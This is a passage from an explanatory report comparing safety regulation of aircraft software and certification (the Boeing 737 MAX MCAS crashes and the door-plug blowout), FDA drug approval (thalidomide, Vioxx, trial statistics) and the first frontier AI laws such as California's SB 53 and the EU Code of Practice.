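|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Show that each condition can change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Make every decision come out both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Run every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | Check the main requirements, with no minimum coverage of the code |
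| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program should sound a warning if the aircraft is low *and* its wheels are up, but the programmer has typed "or" by mistake. A Level C test might try only a low aircraft with its wheels up, and it would pass because the warning sounds. Level B also requires a case in which the warning stays silent, but a high aircraft with its wheels down would satisfy that without exposing the error. Level A requires the tester to change one condition at a time. The tester would then try a low aircraft with its wheels down and find the mistake, because the warning sounds when it should not.

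Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must check much of the work. These steps don't produce an estimate of how often the software will fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage explaining that the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because existing methods gave no results "in which confidence can be placed". The main evidence for DO-178C is that programming errors have caused very few airliner crashes. This record is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much the standard contributed because there is no comparable fleet whose software was developed without it.

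The scheme depends on somebody rating the severity of a failure correctly. If the rating is too low, the developer does less checking and the designers may leave out a backup. Under DO-178C, developers mostly check whether a program meets its requirements, so a perfectly coded program can still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and their position on the wing affected the aircraft's handling when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

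The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from accident investigators and Boeing's own records, so the complaint applies more to the report's judgements than to its basic facts.

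On 29 October 2018, one of these sensors gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people.

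Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as no worse than "major". That rating permits a failure about once in 100,000 hours and does not trigger the rule against single failures. If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor, however reliable the sensor was. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speed, from 0.6 degrees at a time to 2.5. This change should have prompted a thorough reassessment of the hazard.

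The lower rating depended on pilots being able to stop MCAS by using two switches to cut the electrical power that moved the stabiliser. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds. Boeing found that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic, and one of its test pilots took longer than that in a simulator. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

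Some invented figures show how much the assumption matters. Suppose a sensor gives dangerously false readings once in 100,000 flight hours, and crews fail to recover one time in 100. Crashes would then happen once in 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the allowed rate. To meet the limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. Unlike the two crews that later crashed, they survived, because a third pilot travelling in a spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and told them what to do. Their captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention the stabiliser trim cutout switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

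Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months proved that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The committee was right about the system, but the safety rule was sound, because it would have excluded the design if the severity rating had been correct. Nobody with the power to stop the aircraft challenged the rating effectively. Better programming would not have helped, because the software met its requirements.

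The current FAA guidance calls for manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a failure and can respond in time, using a simulator or flight tests in complex situations. This is a clear improvement, but the FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the required action passes the checks, the manufacturer may treat it as successful, so the analysis doesn't distinguish a response that nearly always works from one that usually does.

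The FAA also had a chance to act between the crashes. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive about the procedure for an uncontrolled stabiliser, but the directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada, and allowed it to return to service in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and does not activate repeatedly.

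### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every calculation for an airliner, so it delegates much of the work. Some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, confirm on the FAA's behalf that a system complies with the agency's rules. They know the aircraft well, and US airlines built up an excellent safety record under this arrangement. But the representatives have a conflict of interest, because Boeing pays them and wants its certificate on time.

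The House committee found that in 2013 one representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and false sensor readings. As with the Nimrod's hot-air duct, somebody had identified the danger years before the accident, but colleagues did not investigate the concerns properly and the representative did not pass them to the FAA.

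Boeing also withheld information. It did not give the FAA the simulator result, though no rule required it to. It kept delivering aircraft after learning that the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of them, without telling pilots or the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

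More FAA staff alone might not have solved the problem. According to the committee, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other designs. In an internal survey, 43% of the safety staff who replied thought the FAA delegated too much, and 49% thought the agency would not address safety concerns. These responses are opinions, but the employees were in a good position to see the problem.

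### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed its terms:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command, and face penalties for hiding them.
- The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new design feature before it delegates the approval.
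- The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a fine.
- Large manufacturers must run a safety management system, a form of management-based regulation that was previously voluntary for them.

The law also directed the FAA to require clearer documentation of failures and pilots' response times, which led to part of its 2024 guidance. These changes address fairly directly what went wrong with MCAS, but they work only if the FAA has staff who can recognise a bad assumption.

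Another provision shows how hard it is to apply new standards to an old aircraft. It barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after the end of 2022 without a modern system that helps the crew sort urgent warnings from minor ones. The 737 lacks one, and Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. Congress exempted them just before the deadline, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* reports that certification is in its final stages and that Boeing expects to deliver both versions in 2027.

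### The door plug

The next serious failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Everybody survived, probably in part because the seats next to the opening were empty.

Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Boeing's workers had opened the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets nearby. They did not record this, so no inspector knew to check that the bolts were back in place. The approved design would have held, but this aircraft did not match it. A production certificate's quality system is meant to prevent such mismatches, but it failed here, and the final check before the airworthiness certificate also missed the problem.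 The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said the FAA had not dealt effectively with repeated lapses in the same kind of record-keeping.

The FAA then audited MAX production for six weeks. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed 7 of 13. At Spirit, auditors saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal. These results suggest that the missing bolts were not an isolated mistake, although the number of failed checks is a poor measure of how dangerous each failure was.

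In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an FAA representative to approve an aircraft the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. If that is true, the conflict of interest that Congress tried to reduce in 2020 still existed at Boeing. Later that month the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some airworthiness certificates itself, a power the agency had taken away for the MAX in 2019.

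The production cap probably concerned Boeing more than the fines, which totaled a small fraction of the price of one aircraft. After the blowout, the FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the FAA lifted this limit in October 2025, allowing 42 a month, and approved 47 in May 2026 after reviewing the production lines. In May, the Spokesman-Review still described 42 as a cap. The accounts differ mostly in wording, since Boeing also went through an FAA review before the latest increase.

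By September 2026, a shortage of wings was slowing Boeing's progress towards a steady 47 aircraft a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX at 47 a Month*. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reports that Boeing now aims for 52 a month in 2027.

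## Drug approval: trials before sale, factory inspection and withdrawal

Biologists cannot reliably predict what a new molecule will do in the human body, whereas engineers can calculate much of an airliner's behaviour before anyone flies in it. Regulators therefore make companies test a new drug on people, a few at first and then more, and keep it off the market until officials have judged the results. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. It is another agency that people often propose copying for frontier AI.

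### Two disasters and two laws

A 1906 law let federal officials act against bad medicines already on sale, but a company needed no permission to sell a new one. In 1937 the Massengill company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and sold it as a sweet liquid. The liquid killed about 100 people, many of them children. No law required Massengill to check whether it was poisonous. The company's only offence, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, was to call the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing alcohol.

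The next year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to an FDA history, the act did not specify which tests companies had to run, but officials could block a drug or delay it by asking for more data. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could sell the drug.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors abroad also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, told the US Senate that it harmed an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children overseas.

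Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. She did not need any, because the company had to show that the drug was safe. But the law still allowed about 20,000 Americans to take it without approval, in what Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. The FDA later identified 17 affected births in the United States.

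Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States, Part II* (2024) describes how Kelsey's decision built public support for stronger rules. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, where previously the agency's failure to object had been enough. They also required informed consent from trial participants, reports of side effects and manufacturing controls. The biggest change was that companies had to prove a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. This requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was effective as a sleeping pill. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been holding hearings on drug prices and exaggerated claims, and the thalidomide disaster gave him the votes he needed to pass the amendments.

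### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before giving a new drug to anyone, a company must now file an application with its animal results, its manufacturing method and its plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. An independent ethics committee must also approve the plan. Trials then usually go through three phases:

| Phase | Who takes part | What the company is trying to learn |
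|---|---|---|
| I | A few dozen people, usually healthy | Whether the drug is toxic, and what dose people can tolerate |
| II | Up to a few hundred patients | Whether it seems to work, at what dose, and with what common side effects |
| III | Several hundred to a few thousand patients | Whether it works better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and what less common harms it causes |

A company running a drug trial must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. The FDA can then stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold. It can also impose a hold if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk, which gives the company a reason to answer the FDA's questions.

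RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes a proposed FDA pilot in which outside institutions would help companies write plans for first-in-human trials and also review those plans. This could save time, but an institution is not the best judge of a plan it helped write. Boeing's employees had a similar conflict of interest when they certified Boeing's aircraft for the FAA.

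After the trials, the company submits a huge dossier. The FDA expects data on individual patients so that its statisticians can rerun the analysis and check whether the company left out inconvenient results. European regulators long accepted summaries (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*) but later moved towards the stricter American practice.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, which appears on its label with the doses and warnings. A safety case also applies only to a stated use, but the limit is looser for drugs because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, although the company may not advertise it for those uses.

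Once the drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects, and it can require further studies, change the label or withdraw approval. Its control at this stage is much weaker than before approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. This is probably because companies lose money while they wait for approval, but have less reason to hurry once they have it.

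### Factories

Trials test only the tablets made for them, so they can't show that a tablet from another factory three years later contains the same thing. Good manufacturing practice, a set of rules for drug factories, deals with this, much as Appendix B does for nuclear plants. A factory must check its ingredients, test each batch, keep its equipment clean, and keep records that let an inspector trace a bad tablet to its source. Its quality staff must have the power to reject a batch.

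The blood thinner heparin shows why regulators need to inspect factories as well as require trials. Doctors had used it safely for decades, but in 2007 and 2008 contaminated heparin from China caused severe reactions in American patients, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. No clinical trial of heparin would have prevented this. The FDA had approved the Chinese plant as a supplier without inspecting it, because staff confused it with another plant with a similar name.

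More than 4,800 plants made drugs for the American market in 2022, and 58% of them were abroad, according to *Drug Safety*, a summary of work by GAO, Congress's auditor. American plants almost never know when inspectors are coming. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that foreign plants have generally had up to 12 weeks' notice. An announced inspection is much better at showing that a plant can make good drugs than at showing that it usually does.

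The FDA postponed most foreign inspections during the pandemic, and by 2022 it had a backlog of plants that it had never inspected or had not visited for five years. GAO found that the vacancy rate among the agency's drug inspectors rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16%. The FDA was still evaluating a pilot of unannounced foreign inspections in January 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing. That May, it said it would use them more widely.

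### What 3,000 people cannot show

Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 in 5,000 of the people who take it, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is

(1 − 1/5,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The trials are therefore more likely than not to miss the harm. If two million people then take the drug, about 400 will die. By the rule of three from aircraft certification, finding no cases among 3,000 people shows only that the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. The company would need about 15,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case might have happened without the drug.

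A small increase in a common illness can be even harder to detect. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients normally have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this by 30%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, the company should expect about 20 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. Yet if a million people take the drug for a year, it will cause 3,000 extra heart attacks.

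### Vioxx

In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib), an arthritis painkiller that caused less stomach damage than older drugs. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that the design of the Vioxx trials had largely excluded patients with heart and circulatory disease. But in Western Australia, 69% of patients aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines in 2000 also took medicines for those conditions.

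In 2000 Merck, the manufacturer of Vioxx, gave the FDA results from a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* notes that people at first credited naproxen with protecting the heart. The label did not include information about the risk until April 2002. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found 45 cardiovascular events in the Vioxx group and 25 in the placebo group, and Merck withdrew the drug. By then more than 80 million people worldwide had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and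 colleagues, 2026).

Estimates of the harm vary enormously:

| Basis of the estimate | Extra cases |
|---|---|
| Graham's study of Californian patients, applied to the United States | Nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths |
| Two Merck trials, applied by Graham to the United States | 88,000 to 139,000 |
| An article by the cardiologist Eric Topol, cited by Graham | Up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes |
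| The placebo trial, applied by Moslemzadeh and colleagues to all users worldwide | Potentially 1.3 million major cardiovascular events |

The worldwide figure is probably much too high, because it applies the extra risk from a long trial to everyone who took Vioxx, including people who took it for a few weeks. The American estimates differ mainly because of the risk they assume. The basic calculation is

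extra cases = years of use × normal yearly rate × (relative risk − 1).

At the standard dose, Merck's placebo trial suggested a relative risk of about 2, which makes the last term 1. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), the later publication of the Californian study by Graham's team, found a relative risk of about 1.47 compared with a similar drug, celecoxib. That makes the last term 0.47 and cuts the estimate by more than half. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 2.17, so the result was compatible with almost no extra risk at that dose or with more than the trial had found.

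The number of deaths is even less certain. Graham thought that 30 to 40% of the 88,000 to 139,000 people in his estimate had probably died, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a figure of about 10,000. Tens of thousands of extra heart attacks in the United States seem likely, but any exact figure is doubtful.

Graham worked in the FDA's drug safety office, and he blamed the agency's structure. The office that had approved Vioxx also decided what to do about its later risks, so it had to admit its own mistake before it could act. Graham's office could only try to persuade it to act. He said a senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before Merck withdrew the drug. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reports that FDA officials defended their record at the same hearing, and Graham was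 not a neutral observer of his own office. But his criticism of the structure is convincing whatever the exact number of victims.

He also objected to the standard of proof. A company had to show with 95% confidence that its drug worked before selling it, but he said the FDA then treated the drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% confidence that it was dangerous. A regulator can sensibly demand strong evidence before taking a useful drug from patients, but it doesn't need the same confidence to print a warning.

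In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to order safety studies and label changes, and told it to build a system for searching health records. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether British records could have exposed the risk of Vioxx sooner. One method compared each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their earlier use. It showed a clear signal within two years of launch, while a comparison between patients took three years.

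Those dates are probably optimistic. The researchers knew which drug and illness to examine, while a regulator must search thousands of combinations and will find many false alarms. Use of a new drug also tends to rise over time, which can make patients look more exposed just before they fall ill. Still, health records could probably have strengthened the case for a warning well before 2004.

### What approval costs

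In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 amendments. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the earlier data to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and blamed the law for most of the fall. He found little evidence that it had kept many useless drugs off the market, and calculated that its net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

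The size of this effect is uncertain. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Companies may also have stopped launching near-copies of existing drugs, which would be a small loss. But economists later compared the United States with Britain, where research had also become less productive, and found a steeper decline in the United States. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced innovation, even if he overstated how much.

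Patients also die waiting for good drugs, but they usually don't know that the drugs exist, so their deaths get less publicity than deaths from a bad drug. Officials therefore have reason to be too cautious. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for deadlines, and the typical review time fell from more than two years to about one.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. On those figures, the change was clearly worthwhile. But the same year, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who later wrote about an FDA for AI, and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. FDA staff disputed his data. The two findings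 are compatible, because more reviewers can speed up good decisions while a deadline rushes reviewers into some bad ones.

### One trial or two

For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful trials. A 1997 law allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence, and this has become common. In 2024, 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre needed only one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study.

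In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biological medicines, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would be the default for drug approval. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* reports their argument that a major trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and that two badly designed trials prove little. Steven Grossman, a consultant quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026), replied that he had worked on drugs that did very well in one trial and worse in the next.

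Suppose 100 drugs reach their final trials and 30 of them work. Suppose also that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5% of the time.

| | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 27 | 1.75 |
| Two trials | 24.3 | 0.04 |

The second trial screens out nearly all the useless drugs, but it also rejects almost three good ones and adds years of delay. Makary and Prasad are right that the benefit depends on the trials being independent, because two trials with the same flaw can both give the wrong answer. But their argument is stronger for effectiveness than for safety, since dropping a trial may also halve the number of people who can be checked for rare harms.

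Both men have since left the FDA. The agency's revised draft guidance treats one trial plus supporting evidence as a routine route to approval, but not the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). On 14 October 2026 the FDA also announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases (Jensen, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026). Flexibility makes the most sense for these drugs because some rare diseases have too few patients for a large trial.

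Improving a measurement that usually goes with good health does not always improve health. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting patients to live longer. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives an estimate that these drugs killed about 50,000 Americans a year. An early trial had found nine deaths among patients taking one such drug and one among those taking a placebo, but nobody published it.

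### An FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell examine the conditions that make approval regulation possible and find that frontier AI lacks several of them. They do not argue that approval regulation is the best way to regulate medicines.

A drug company asks for approval of a particular molecule, and each patient who takes it adds evidence about the same product. But a frontier model can change after release, because customers can train it further or connect it to software that lets it take actions. Either change may make it more dangerous. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs approval, and how far an accident with one version is evidence about the others.

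This problem comes from generality more than from AI itself. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Officials can test a medical device against its stated purpose.

The possible harms of frontier AI are also hard to specify. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, how to measure the damage and what usually happens next. AI developers use "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model behave badly, but testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial firms ran before 2008, which did not include a bad enough fall in house prices. A drug usually harms patients one at a time, so the FDA can act after the first hundred cases. If an AI system helped somebody start an epidemic,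 a regulator might have only that one case to learn from.

An AI model may also be dangerous before its release, because a thief could copy and use it, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval before a large training run, or even to operate a large data centre. Drug law offers a partial precedent, because a company needs permission to test a drug in people years before it can ask to sell it. A regulator could likewise divide AI development into stages and have the power to halt it at each one.

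Like the FDA, an AI regulator could also specify tests, see all the results rather than only a summary, inspect developers and collect incident reports. It would have more trouble knowing what companies were doing, because an AI company can test a model entirely on its own computers, whereas drug trials involve hospitals, doctors and ethics committees, so a company can hardly hide one. Large training runs need so much computing power that data centre operators may notice them, but training methods that need less computing power, or a move abroad, would weaken that check. Withdrawal would also be less effective, because a regulator cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

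Carpenter and Ezell worry mainly about enforcement and the lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk. They suggest learning from lighter rules first, as American drug regulation did between 1906 and 1962. Congress passed both of its major drug laws after a disaster. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that this approach is flawed for AI because the worst risks may leave conditions that are hard to escape. *Certified Safe* calls for governments to start preparing now, although it too lists steps that should come before approval regulation applies to frontier models.

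Supporters of approval can reply that it has its main effect long before the regulator makes any decision. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company runs more tests, and runs them the way the FDA wants, because it knows the FDA can refuse approval. The company also needs to keep the FDA's trust because it will submit more drugs and earns most from its newest ones. AI developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so this pressure could be stronger for them. Even a regulator that almost never refused a model might make developers test much more carefully. This is a serious argument for the bills that would require review before release.

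The reply depends on the regulator requiring the right tests. A drug company that has to measure liver damage will drop toxic molecules early, and patients will be safer. If an AI regulator relied on a test that did not measure real danger, developers would have just as strong a reason to build models that pass it, and the public might be no safer.

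## The first frontier AI laws: published frameworks, incident reports and audits

California and the European Union require developers of frontier models to write down how they manage the worst risks, follow what they wrote, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Neither requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

California adopted this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Newsom then commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out in June 2025 and favoured transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Three months later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier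 Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training as well as the original run. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains four main requirements:

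- A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework describes how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages the risks of using its models internally.
- By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.
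- A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- It may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act. Once an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

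Large developers must also send the Office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A large developer that fails to publish or report, or that breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Because developers must follow their frameworks, SB 53 goes beyond disclosure into management-based regulation, much like the rules requiring hazard plans at American meat plants. But it provides no inspectors to check whether the frameworks are any good, and it leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the developer. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition identifies which risks developers must manage but sets no limit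 on them. One developer could release a model with an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of such a catastrophe each year, another could accept 1 in 100, and both could comply without publishing a number. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version of the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans.

Legislators also weakened the checks on those plans. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's later analysis. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered.

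When a law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer gains from vague wording, at least in court, because a vague promise is harder to break than an exact one. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disagreed and said that the wording of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

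### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It started as a stronger bill and became much more like SB 53 before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making large developers pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. CSIS compares the main provisions with those of the European Union:

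| | Independent check | Deadline for reporting an incident | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None in the act |
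| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Expected, with exceptions | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mainly under a separate EU directive |

Illinois's audit requirement is the biggest difference among the state laws. California and New York considered outside checks but removed them after the industry objected. An audit could reveal that a company ignores its own procedures, but it is less likely to reveal that a procedure everyone follows is bad. The first problem is roughly what happened at Boeing, when workers failed to record the removal of a door plug.

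Audits also need competent auditors whom the developer does not control. Auditors can fail, as QinetiQ did when it approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. California took up this problem in 2026 with AB 1405, on the registration and conduct of AI auditors, and SB 813, on independent bodies that verify AI systems. These measures could improve the supply of auditors, but that is different from requiring a developer to hire one.

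### Where the European Union goes further

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and the Commission can add models trained with less. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that three models exceed the Californian threshold and about fifteen more fall between it and the EU's. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their newest models.

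The AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Its wording is broad, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code, a developer must define tiers of risk, say which risks it will accept, and justify its choice. It must allow a safety margin and may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who led part of the drafting, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code also calls for an outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts.

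The developer still chooses the level of risk, as in California, but the EU's AI Office receives the justification and the Commission can act if it is inadequate. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation. These powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to know how willingly the Commission will use them.

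### What a reader can check in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller document that it keeps for the EU. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, so a promise that appears only in that framework is harder to enforce under SB 53.

The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each area except manipulation has three tiers, described in words. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI has not worked out tiers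 for manipulation because it considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it.

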